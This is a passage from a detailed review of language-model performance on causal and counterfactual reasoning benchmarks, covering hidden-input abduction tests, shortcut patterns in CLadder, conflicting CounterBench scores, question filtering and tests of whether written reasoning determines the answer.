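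They argue that many earlier tests of counterfactual reasoning omit abduction. One such test asks what 27 + 62 would be if the numbers were in base 9. Finding the answer, 100, requires no inference about the original sum. The Nuv and Wrox question in CounterBench and the candle question in CLadder have the same limitation.

### The same problems with the hidden input revealed

Vashishtha and colleagues wrote each problem in two versions, one that hides r and one that reveals it. The programs fall into four groups: those with a few branches, like the one above; those with longer, nested branches; those that repeat a calculation in a loop; and those with three hidden inputs. When the inputs were revealed, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect. The table shows exact-match scores, in per cent, when the inputs were hidden.

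| Model | Short branches | Long branches | Loops | Three hidden inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 4.4 | 41.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9 | 73.0 | 58.5 | 41.3 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 42.3 |

According to the paper, reasoning models score less than half on counterfactuals, but these two models do so only on programs with three hidden inputs. On long branches, o4-mini lost at most about 10 points. The drop was largest for models without built-in reasoning, which mostly scored below 10% on loops but above 70% when the input was revealed.

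Some of the drop may come from the extra arithmetic. In one of the loop problems, the output was 36 with x = 10, and the question is what it would have been with x = 8. If the model knows that r is 9, it simulates eight rounds of the loop and gets 23. If it has to find r first by trying every value from 5 to 9, it simulates 50 more rounds, ten for each value. Both r = 7 and r = 8 give 35, just one less than the actual output. A model that understands abduction but sometimes makes calculation mistakes will therefore score lower when r is hidden. An equally long calculation with nothing hidden would be a better comparison.

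Models also seem to stop after finding one value that fits. On short branches, o4-mini scored 91.1 on F1 but 76.2 on exact match, and GPT-4o scored 50.6 and 25.6.

The mathematics problems are everyday stories with one quantity left unstated. In one, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at 68 dollars each, with a 14% discount and an unknown service fee per tray, and the total is 353.88 dollars. The task is to find what 11 trays would have cost. The 6 discounted trays cost 350.88 dollars, so the fees were 3 dollars, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would therefore have cost 643.28 + 5.50 = 648.78 dollars.

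Revealing the fee raised the scores of all eight models tested, by 7 to 25 points. GPT-4o scored 93.1% with the hidden quantity revealed and 68.6% without it, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.1% and 82.2%. However, Ravi's problem can be solved without working out the fee. Every cost in it is proportional to the number of trays, so dividing the total by 6 and multiplying by 11 gives the right answer. This wouldn't work for some of the other problems, which have a fixed fee per order.

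### Training on short branches

Vashishtha and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models only on short-branch programs. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In reinforcement learning (GRPO), they received a reward for giving exactly the right set of answers. The table shows exact-match scores as percentages.

| Model and training | Short branches | Long branches | Three hidden inputs | Loops |
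|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B, supervised | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 3B, none | 11.8 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 3B, supervised | 53.2 | 34.7 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| 3B, reinforcement | 55.2 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
| 7B, none | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| 7B, supervised | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| 7B, reinforcement | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

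Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on every kind of program the models had not trained on, even with the 1.5B model, which learned the training task much less well than its supervised counterpart. Reinforcement learning on code also improved all three models on the mathematics problems, whereas supervised fine-tuning did not.

Supervised fine-tuning raised scores on problems with three hidden inputs at every model size, so Vashishtha and colleagues go too far when they describe it as failing on these as well as on loops and mathematics. Reinforcement learning had modest success on loops. The 7B model reached 8.1%, while the model that wrote the solutions for supervised fine-tuning scored 63.1%.

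The training programs were also narrow, which may have put supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Supervised fine-tuning on UniCo's more varied questions did improve Qwen3-4B's score on executable counterfactuals.

Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the written solutions on planning and execution. The planning grade measured whether a solution worked back from the output to the hidden value and then forward to the new output, and the execution grade measured whether the calculations were correct. Larger untrained models calculated better but did not plan better, and the 7B model planned better than the 32B model on three of the four kinds of program. Models trained with reinforcement learning got the best planning grades throughout, but their execution was much worse on loops and on programs with three hidden inputs, so they often chose a sound method and then miscalculated.

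The planning grades partly reflect a preference for one method. Under the grading instructions, a solution that starts by trying every possible value of r gets the lowest grade. Vashishtha and colleagues list this as a typical failure, along with assuming an arbitrary value and getting lost in needless cases. Assuming that r is 3 skips abduction, but trying all seven values in the program above and keeping those that fit is a valid way to perform abduction.

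### Errors at each stage

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divided the task differently, into four stages. They tested each stage separately and gave the model the correct results of all earlier stages. In one of their examples, a student from a low-income family studied 5 hours a week without a tutoring tool and scored 78 on an exam, and the question is what the score would have been with the tool.

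1. Identify the variables. The tool is the exposure, family income is a background factor, study time is the mediator, and the exam score is the outcome.
2. Build the graph. The tool affects the score both directly and through study time, and income can affect the other three variables.
3. Identify the intervention. The student now uses the tool.
4. Predict the result. Study time rises to 9 hours and the score to 85.

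On 11 datasets of text, images, arithmetic and code, models built the graph well, with F1 scores mostly above 90, and were generally good at identifying the intervention. They made most of their errors in identifying the variables and predicting the result. The table gives F1 scores for two models on CRASS, a set of everyday what-if questions, and on HumanEval-Exe, which asks what a program would do.

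| Model and dataset | Identify exposure | Identify mediator | Predict new mediator | Predict new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CRASS | 92.3 | 87.4 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5, HumanEval-Exe | 69.3 | 63.2 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, CRASS | 88.5 | 81.2 | 70.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, HumanEval-Exe | 67.8 | 61.9 | 47.7 | 41.2 |

Llama 4 Scout was weakest at prediction. On code, GPT-5 had more trouble identifying the variables than predicting the result once it had them.

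The scores for mediators depend on debatable labels. In one CRASS question, a woman opens a treasure chest, and the model has to say what would have happened if she had not. The answer key labels the release of a lock as the mediator and possession of a key as a background factor, although the question mentions neither. A model could lose points here even if it understood the scenario.

Yang and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought, self-consistency with five attempts, and tree-of-thought prompting on the variables that a question leaves unstated. Tree-of-thought prompting has the model explore and score five branching lines of reasoning. The table shows the average gain in F1 points across four models and six datasets, calculated from the published results.

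| Prompt | Identify mediator | Predict new mediator | Predict new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 6.2 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Self-consistency | 7.3 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Tree-of-thought | 7.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

All three helped less with the outcome than with the mediator, and the more elaborate prompts added at most about a point to the gain from plain chain-of-thought. Yang and colleagues think that tree-of-thought sometimes leads models to overanalyse. For example, when asked why a marathon runner collapsed, a model using it suggested overexertion or a lack of training instead of the expected answer, dehydration. Overexertion seems a reasonable answer too, so the labels may again be part of the problem.

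They did not test these prompts on building the graph or identifying the intervention, where most models had little room to improve. To identify the exposure, background factors and factual outcome, they instead gave models tools that find names in text, detect objects in images or parse code. When a model went through all the stages by itself, the tools raised its score for the final outcome by 1 to 4 points, prompting by 3 to 11, and both together by 5 to 14.

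None of the study's four stages is abduction, and its arithmetic dataset uses other number bases. We therefore cannot tell from it how many counterfactual errors begin with a wrong inference about something hidden.

### The order of difficulty depends on what is given

*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) distinguishes the information needed to answer a question from the reasoning needed. When a question supplies a complete structural causal model, as in Lu and colleagues' tests, the three levels differ only in the calculation they require.

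When the causal model is complete, an interventional question is often the easiest, because it only requires calculating forward from causes to effects. An associational question can also require working backwards, because an observed effect is evidence about its causes. Lu and colleagues therefore treat association as harder than intervention in this case. They note that intervention is again the harder of the two if the question also includes an observation made after the intervention, because it then requires both kinds of calculation.

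A counterfactual question requires working backwards from what happened in the actual world, then forwards in an imaginary one. A twin network combines both worlds in a single causal graph, with a second copy of every variable except the noise terms. For the treated patient who recovered, the first copy records the treatment and the recovery. In the second, we set the treatment to "untreated" and calculate the chance of recovery. The copies share their noise terms, so what happened in the actual world informs the answer about the imaginary one.

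Han and colleagues proved a limit on how much harder a twin network makes the calculation. The amount of computation standard methods need depends mainly on a graph's treewidth, which measures how interconnected it is. If a graph has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. For example, a graph of true-or-false variables with treewidth 3 requires handling four variables together, which have 16 combinations. Its twin network requires handling at most eight together, which have 256 combinations, the square of 16. On random models, the difference was smaller on average than this limit might suggest. Because of the limit, a program that can answer the interventional questions about a fully specified model in reasonable time can answer the counterfactual ones too.

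The language models in Lu and colleagues' study got few counterfactual questions right. In the solutions that the researchers read, no model tried to build a twin network or infer the noise terms, either before or after reinforcement learning. Explaining the twin network in the prompt made little difference to accuracy, even though the explanation also stated that each variable has a separate noise term for every combination of its causes, like the independent noise in the patient example. Long calculations and strict scoring may partly explain why accuracy stayed low.

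On CLadder, whose questions supply a graph and selected probabilities, the order of difficulty is different again. In the test by Clarke and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off did better on the effect of treatment on the treated, a counterfactual quantity, than on correlation. On two other associational types, it scored 74.9% for the overall probability of an event and 92.3% for explaining away, where evidence for one cause makes another less likely. Among the small open models that Yu and Zhou tested, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.2% on associations, 59.8% on interventions and 53.8% on counterfactuals. Since a guess is right half the time, the order of these scores is weak evidence of which questions the model could solve.

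### The gap in newer models

The hidden-input tests by Vashishtha and colleagues cover models up to o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, so they do not show how large the gap is for the models of late 2026. The what-if benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes GPT-5.5 but has no matching interventional questions.

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer. It has three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages. For a passage about a heart patient, the questions ask what caused the reduced blood flow, what a procedure to open the artery would achieve, and whether detecting the blockage earlier would have reduced the damage. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly when given no worked examples.

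| Model | Cause stated in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |

The newer models scored higher at every level, but they still scored 9 to 10 points lower on counterfactuals than on interventions, a gap almost as large as GPT-4o's. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4o's counterfactual score by about a point and raised Llama 3.3 70B's by about 5. Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%.

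Abduction cannot explain most of this gap, because these questions generally leave no hidden quantity to infer. Counterfactual questions require the model to contradict something the passage says, while an intervention adds a new event to it. Li and colleagues found that models strayed from the passage more often at the higher levels, which suggests that setting aside a stated fact is difficult in itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the wrong options separately for each question, so those for the counterfactual questions may be more tempting.

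Testing abduction separately would help distinguish between these explanations. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) has language models write structural causal models as programs, adding one variable at a time, and then uses the programs to generate questions with known answers. Training on programs with meaningless variable names improved performance on medical content that the models had not trained on. *CauSim* has separate abduction questions, in which the model must infer hidden values from observed ones. Other questions ask the model to compute observed values from hidden ones, predict the effect of an intervention, or answer a full counterfactual. If a model answers the abduction and intervention questions about a program correctly but gets the counterfactual wrong, it has trouble combining the two steps.

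## Could the high scores come from patterns in the tests?

A public program generates CLadder's questions, so researchers can test a model on new ones. This guards against memorised answers, but a model can still learn regularities in how the questions are written. In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues described many such regularities and called them the most likely explanation for recent models' high scores. They showed convincingly that a high overall score on CLadder does not establish that a model is using causal inference. It is less clear that the regularities explain reasoning models' scores, and some of their own results suggest that they don't.

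### Answering with two numbers

Clarke and colleagues found a rule that answers nearly all of CLadder's questions about average treatment effects, which ask whether an action would increase or decrease the chance of an outcome:

1. Take the first two probabilities in the question, which give the chance of the outcome without the treatment and with it.
2. If the second is larger, conclude that the treatment increases the chance. Otherwise, conclude that it decreases the chance.
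3. Check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", and answer yes or no accordingly.

The rule works on the question about the manager's signature because the signature raises the chance of losing the job in both groups of CEOs. It doesn't use the graph, the second group or how often each group occurs. Some CLadder questions list seven probabilities, but the first two are still enough. A very similar rule works for questions about the effect of treatment on the treated.

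The rule fails when a treatment has opposite effects in two groups and the second group's effect, weighted by the group's size, is larger. In the earlier research aircraft example, using the dust collector lowers the chance of useful data by 15.2 points on flights without the sensor and raises it by 9.5 points on flights with it. Only 12.9% of flights carry the sensor, so the first two numbers give the right direction. If 90% carried it, the collector would raise the chance by about 7 points (0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × 15.2), and the rule would give the wrong answer. Since the rule almost always works on CLadder, such questions must be rare there.

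Comparing two probabilities is the correct method when nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome. A right answer in those cases doesn't show whether the model checked for confounders or would have made the same comparison anyway.

### Answers built into the generator

Clarke and colleagues also examined the generator's code. In the "easy" version of the dataset, causal effects point in a consistent direction across the 37 stories with meaningful words, and the "hard" version reverses these directions. Within either version, a model could often answer from the story without reading the probabilities.

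A model that had learned the directions from the easy version would do badly on the hard one. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on scored 94.2% on the easy version, 94.5% on the hard one, 94.1% on nonsense stories and 95.2% on stories that contradict common sense. Clarke and colleagues report these scores to show that their new questions are about as difficult as the originals, but the scores also indicate that GPT-5.5 was not relying on common sense about the stories to answer.

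The second built-in pattern appears in graphs where X and Y both cause V. X cannot affect Y there, so the answer doesn't depend on the probabilities. A causal reasoner should infer this from the graph, so doing so is hardly a shortcut.

Collider bias questions have a simpler pattern. The answer is always no when the question asks whether X affects Y, and always yes when it asks whether X does not affect Y. The generator calculates a correlation and prints it in the question but never uses it to set the answer.

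### What a random forest learned

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest to find out how much of the high scores such patterns could explain. A random forest is a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the first probability is larger than the second. The forest received the length of the question, the number of probabilities, the values of the first, second and last probabilities, the products of these three, and whether certain words occurred, such as "decrease", "more likely" or "not". It received no graph and no information about what the words mean.

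The table shows the forest's and GPT-5.5's accuracy, in per cent, on the same 9,866 questions. The forest's scores are averages over ten rounds. In each round, it trained on nine tenths of the questions and answered the rest.

| Question type | Questions | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning off | GPT-5.5, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 432 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 1,200 | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
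| Average treatment effect | 1,200 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Overall probability | 1,200 | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Explaining away | 1,200 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Correlation | 1,200 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| Natural indirect effect | 1,200 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Natural direct effect | 1,200 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Backdoor adjustment | 74 | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 960 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
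| All | 9,866 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 |

The forest, a classifier that does no causal reasoning, scored 86.8% on CLadder, higher than GPT-5.5 with reasoning off. A score of 85% is therefore not enough by itself to show that a model reasons causally.

However, some of the forest's inputs are less superficial than they sound. Take a question that gives the overall probability of X (a), the probability of Y without X (b) and the probability of Y with X (c), and asks whether Y is more likely than not. The correct calculation is:

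P(Y) = (1 − a) × b + a × c = b − ab + ac

If the question lists the numbers in this order, b is the second probability, ab is the product of the first and second, and ac is the product of the first and last. The forest therefore received all three terms of the correct formula. It also received the terms needed for correlation questions such as the one about the alarm, where comparing 40/73 with 10/27 uses the same kinds of terms. On these two types of question, the forest may have approximated the right calculation, which requires no causal inference. When Clarke and colleagues instead gave a forest all the probabilities and a numerical summary of the text from BERT, an older language model, the forest scored 76.2%.

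### Where the forest's patterns do not explain the scores

Deterministic counterfactuals, such as the question about the candle, give rules instead of probabilities. The forest could detect whether a question contained "and", "or" or "not", but not which events these words connected, and it did no better than chance. GPT-5.5's score rose from 70.1% to 94.0% with reasoning on, and the scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol rose by similar amounts. Patterns of the kind the forest learned do not explain these gains.

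Memorisation is harder to exclude for deterministic counterfactuals. When the generator could produce fewer than 1,200 different questions of a type, Clarke and colleagues included every one. Their 960 deterministic counterfactuals are therefore all that their settings allow, and many probably also appear among the 41,748 questions published with CLadder, so a model could have seen the exact questions in training. But a memorised yes or no should also be available with reasoning off, so memorisation does not easily explain the 24-point gain from turning reasoning on. Exposure to CLadder's published solutions may also have taught the model a method for applying such rules.

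The collider bias results are also evidence against the high scores coming from learned patterns. The word "not" determines the answer to these questions, so a model that had learned the generator's patterns should find them the easiest type. But with reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored only 58.6% on them and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7%. Neither model used the pattern consistently or reasoned correctly about colliders.

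All three models with reasoning on scored between 88.3% and 88.6% on the effect of treatment on the treated, where the forest was almost perfect. Such similar scores could mean that the answer key is wrong or debatable for about a tenth of these questions. The forest could still match the key by learning its peculiarities from examples, which a model can't do by reasoning from the question. Comparing which questions the three models got wrong would show whether errors in the key explain their scores.

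### Exposure to the generator

Language models can also learn to do well on CLadder from a modest number of answers. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on published CLadder questions and tested them on the newly generated ones. Training rewarded only the final answer, with no written steps. Before training, the models scored between 52.1% and 63.9%. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

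The four models improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned surface features, because larger models should learn causal inference faster. Their interpretation is plausible, but any task easy enough for a 3-billion-parameter model could also produce similar curves.

Many commercial models have probably also seen CLadder data. More than 380 papers cite the benchmark, over 20 other evaluations have used its data, and many public repositories contain copies. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked to. They plot accuracy against release date and find a steady rise since 2023, as expected if newer models had seen more of this data. But newer models are also better at mathematics and logic, which could also explain the rise. They also cite earlier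 work by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which found CLadder among the benchmarks least vulnerable to shortcuts based on simple features of the wording.

Two of the models that Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned provide a better test. They chose these two because CLadder was probably not in the models' training data, and they regard the low scores before fine-tuning as consistent with this. Dai and colleagues tested the same two models, also without causal training, and obtained much higher scores. The table shows percentage accuracy on CLadder and CounterBench.

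| Model and benchmark | Clarke and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, CLadder | 55.3 | 74.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, CLadder | 63.9 | 78.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, CounterBench | 50.4 | 58.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, CounterBench | 50.4 | 68.3 |

The two studies used different sets of CLadder questions, but GPT-5.5 scored nearly the same on all versions, which suggests that the choice of set matters little. The results more likely differ because the models in Dai and colleagues' test could write out a solution before answering. If so, a model can score well above 70% on CLadder without having learned the generator's patterns, and a low score may mean only that the model had to answer immediately.

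### Deleting information that the answer depends on

If a model scores well on questions that lack necessary information, it must be getting the answers from something other than that information. Clarke and colleagues deleted the opening statement that sets up the imaginary world, then the description of the graph, then both. Across five frontier models, these deletions lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

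Without the arrows, the questions formally have no single answer, because different graphs can call for different calculations, but a reader can often work out the graph from the remaining text. The question about the manager's signature, for example, still includes all its probabilities. Anyone familiar with offices would assume that the CEO's decision comes first, and the listed probabilities suggest adjusting for it. The small drop could therefore reflect this kind of inference. Repeating the deletions on nonsense stories would test this, because words like "zory" and "gwet" give no clue about which comes first.

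Next, Clarke and colleagues deleted the first probability, the second, or all the given information. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. They argue that it should have fallen to 50%, because no correct calculation was possible.

For the first two deletions, 50% is the wrong expectation. Suppose a question depends on which of two probabilities is larger, and one of them is missing. If the remaining one is 90%, it is probably the larger. When both are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, someone who guesses this way is right 75% of the time:

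∫₀¹ max(p, 1 − p) dp = 3/4

CLadder's probabilities do not follow this distribution exactly, but a sensible guess is still right more often than a coin flip. About 15% of the questions are about collider bias, backdoor adjustment or deterministic counterfactuals, and their answers do not depend on a probability. A model that got 90% of these right and guessed at random on the rest would score about 56% overall.

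These objections are weaker when all the given information is missing. Only the story and the wording of the question remain, so models that stay well above chance must be relying partly on what usually happens or on learned patterns. But a model that makes a plausible guess when the facts are missing may still use them when they are given. The models had to answer yes or no, so they could not say that information was missing. The published ranges also combine the five models, so they don't show whether reasoning changes how much a model depends on the deleted text.

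### Deleting one word at a time

In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues deleted single tokens from questions about overall probabilities. They ran each question 100 times unchanged and 100 times without each token. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong nearly every time. On a second question, almost identical apart from the variable names, it was right only 8% of the time. Deleting any of several unimportant words raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

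A model that did the calculation would not behave like this. However, the experiment appears to have used GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, since the paper labels runs with reasoning separately. GPT-5.2 got 74.9% of these questions right with reasoning off and 99.1% with it on. The experiment is good evidence that the model's immediate answers depend on incidental details of wording, but it does not show that answers reached through a written calculation are as sensitive to them. All the questions were also associational, so the results provide little evidence about interventions or counterfactuals.

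### Conflicting scores on CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench to test whether success on CLadder carries over to similar questions. Their prompt asked for a one-word answer. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% with reasoning off and 50.3% with it on. They conclude that whatever the models do on CLadder does not generalise.

Other researchers have measured much higher scores. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% in an additional test that Wang and colleagues ran for their what-if benchmark, and five other recent models scored between 76.7% and 85.7%. Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, scored 67.6% in Dai and colleagues' test, where its built-in reasoning was turned off but it could still write out a solution.

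The one-word prompt probably accounts for much of the gap when reasoning is off, since CounterBench's long chains are hard to follow without writing anything down. In the original *CounterBench* tests, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, scoring exactly 50% in each. A score close to 50% is therefore typical of a model that always gives the same answer. The scoring has a third category for unreadable responses, which lowered one older model's score to 9.8% with CausalCoT.

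GPT-5.5 also scored 50.3% with reasoning on, which is harder to explain because it could then work through the chain before giving its one-word answer. Ambiguous questions may have contributed. In an example from Dai and colleagues, Blaf causes Ziklo, either of them causes Trune, Trune causes Vork, and Vork causes Lumbo. Blaf has a 20% chance of occurring, and we observe Trune. The question is whether Lumbo would occur "if not Ziklo instead of Ziklo".

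The answer key lists "yes", which is correct if every effect occurs exactly when its stated causes do. Ziklo then occurs only with Blaf, so Trune could not have occurred without Blaf. Blaf still occurs if we remove Ziklo, and it leads to Lumbo through Trune and Vork. But if effects can also have unstated causes, Ziklo might have occurred without Blaf, and the answer is uncertain.

Ambiguity alone cannot explain the conflict, because Wang and colleagues used the same benchmark. They report a score of 83.57% for GPT-5.5, but no whole number of correct answers out of 1,200 gives that percentage, so they must have used a sample, left out some responses or averaged several runs. If they left out unreadable responses, the score would be too high. Even so, only a very unusual selection would turn chance performance into 84%.

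Clarke and colleagues' results are also suspiciously uniform. Models as different as Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-5.6 Sol (with reasoning turned on) all scored within about two points of 50%. A problem with the instructions or the scoring is a more likely explanation than a complete lack of ability in all of them. Reporting how often each model answered yes would be a simple first check.

The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, which shows that this benchmark has patterns too. If all the rules in a question join causes with "and", and no event follows from another's absence, then removing an early cause prevents every event that depends on it, and the answer is no. A yes requires an alternative cause or a rule like "Plog occurs if Druk does not", so words like "or" and "not" are useful clues. It is still odd that these clues would help on CounterBench when the forest was trained on CLadder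 and scored at chance on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals.

After fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions, the four open models scored between 59.2% and 71.5% on CounterBench. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns from exposure to CLadder, their CounterBench scores should have improved somewhat too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models do not seem to rely on the features that the forest and the fine-tuned models use. This weakens their main explanation, because they have not identified the patterns that the commercial models supposedly learned.

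### Questions that a lower-level calculation can answer

Some questions test less than their label implies even if their wording contains no clues. Dai and colleagues call an interventional or counterfactual question "causally naive" if a calculation from a lower level gives the right answer. For interventions, they use a rule from Pearl's do-calculus:

1. Delete all arrows that leave the treatment.
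2. Check whether any open path still connects the treatment to the outcome, given the observed evidence.
3. If none does, P(outcome | do(treatment)) equals P(outcome | treatment), and the question is naive.

In the patient example, deleting the arrow from treatment to recovery leaves the path treatment ← severity → recovery, so the question is not naive. If doctors had assigned the treatment by tossing a coin, no path would remain, and the observed rates would give the right answer.

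A counterfactual question is naive if the evidence concerns only things the treatment could not have affected, because the observed case then gives no information about how the treatment worked. For natural direct and indirect effects, the condition is that nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome.

When Dai and colleagues generated questions without a filter, 57.9% of the interventional and counterfactual ones were naive. Their filter reduced this to 37.9%. On the filtered set, Qwen3-8B scored 29.3% on naive questions and 17.1% on the others. The table shows percentages for five types.

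| Question type | Naive before filtering | Naive after filtering | Accuracy, naive | Accuracy, not naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 73.5 | 39.2 | 48.6 | 17.8 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 73.5 | 36.8 | 46.5 | 6.0 |
| Counterfactual probability | 35.6 | 26.6 | 44.0 | 12.1 |
| Natural direct effect | 95.5 | 88.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Natural indirect effect | 95.5 | 90.1 | 13.9 | 7.1 |

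The gap is 31 to 41 points within each of the first three types, but 12 points overall. The overall gap is smaller because questions about natural effects are difficult and nearly all of them remain naive after filtering, which lowers the average for naive questions.

Arithmetic errors contribute to the gap, along with missing causal knowledge. Adjusting for a confounder requires more arithmetic than comparing two observed rates, and Qwen3-8B often miscalculates. Filtering the questions had a small effect on training. Models trained on filtered questions scored 1.7 points higher on UniCo's test than models trained on the same number of unfiltered ones.

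### What a sound test needs

Clarke and colleagues suggest three remedies. A generator could imitate real causal systems so closely that its patterns would be useful outside the test, which they consider unlikely. Its creators could keep both the generator and its questions private. Or researchers could compare every language model they test with a simple classifier trained on the public data.

Keeping a generator secret prevents models from learning its patterns in advance, but some questions may still be answerable by ordinary comparisons. Researchers can find these questions by training a classifier and reporting its score for each question type. The overall score alone would not have shown the difference between collider bias and deterministic counterfactuals. Researchers should also check whether the classifier's inputs contain the correct formula, as some of the forest's inputs did.

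The most informative questions are those where a known shortcut and the correct method give different answers. In the aircraft question with the sensor on 90% of flights, for example, the two-number rule gives the wrong answer, so a model has to adjust for the sensor to get it right. Each such question also needs a naive counterpart with an equally long calculation, to separate causal errors from arithmetic errors.

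Deletion tests, like the CaLM test with needed facts removed, should include some complete questions and let the model answer that it cannot tell. Researchers should also work out how often a sensible guesser would be right about the incomplete ones. In a related check on their what-if benchmark, Wang and colleagues graded answers that only restated the question. These scored 6 out of 100, so fluent repetition alone scored poorly. They also had Claude Sonnet 5, a model from a different company, regrade all the answers, and it ranked the six models in the same order as GPT-5.4, the original grader.

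Dai and colleagues found problems in 8 of 50 randomly chosen CLadder questions: 2 lacked necessary information, 5 were ambiguous and 1 had the wrong answer. In the question with the wrong answer, 52% of cases are "zuph", and "uvzi" occurs in 58% of these and 23% of the others. The overall probability of uvzi is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23, or about 41%, but the answer key has "yes" for whether uvzi is more likely than not. A model that calculates should answer "no", so a model that repeatedly agrees with the key on questions like this has probably learned from the dataset.

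A comparison must also use the same prompts and scoring for all models, give them enough room to write their answers, and count unreadable answers separately. Otherwise it may measure the effect of the instructions more than differences between the models, as the conflicting CounterBench results suggest.

Asking linked questions about one case would make shortcuts even less useful. For the patients in the first example, the questions could be whether treated patients recover more often than untreated ones and whether treating everyone would raise the recovery rate. The correct answers are no and yes. A model that compares the two recovery rates within one form of the disease would answer yes to both, while one that compares the overall rates would answer no to both. If a model gets credit only when both answers are right, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and each additional yes/no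 question about the case halves that.

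## Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

A language model can write a correct causal derivation and still give an answer that doesn't depend on it. For the patients in the first example, it might apply the backdoor formula correctly but recommend the treatment only because medicine usually helps. Another model might advise against the treatment because it compared the overall recovery rates of 50% and 68%. This reasoning is wrong, but the answer depends on it. Faithfulness concerns only whether the answer depends on the reasoning, not whether the reasoning describes the causal structure correctly.

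### Intervening on the written steps

To test for dependence, researchers change the written steps and leave the question alone. They cut the reasoning short, replace it with random text or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. (The irrelevant prefix in CausalFlip was a change to the training examples, so it tested something else.)

Ideally, the question affects the answer only through the reasoning:

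question → reasoning → answer

But the question may also affect the answer directly:

question → reasoning → answer, and question → answer

The second arrow runs directly from the question to the answer, so a familiar story or a misleading hint can decide the answer regardless of the written reasoning. Researchers can test for this by keeping the reasoning fixed and changing something in the question that should not affect the answer. This measures a controlled direct effect, one of the quantities in CauGym.

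Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, used both kinds of change on arithmetic, mathematics and logic tasks. They replaced the model's steps with random ones, and separately added a hint that the user believes a particular wrong answer. Together, the two results give four possible structures.

| Structure | Random steps lower accuracy | Wrong hint lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|
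| Ideal chain | yes | no |
| Common cause (the steps only accompany the answer) | no | yes |
| Full connection | yes | yes |
| Isolation | no | no |

Fu and colleagues report each drop in accuracy as a share of the largest possible drop. On three-digit multiplication, random steps lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2%, a relative drop of 34.1%, while the hint lowered it only to 98.2%. This is an ideal chain, because the answer depended on the steps and very little on the hint. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 94.6% with its own steps and 93.2% with random ones, and the hint made no difference, so they class this case as isolation. GPT-4 may have memorised these problems or been able to solve them without writing out the steps.

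### Ordinary, distilled and reinforcement-trained models

The ordinary models had the ideal structure on 30% of tasks on average. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's solutions, had it on 50%. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, had it on 83%.

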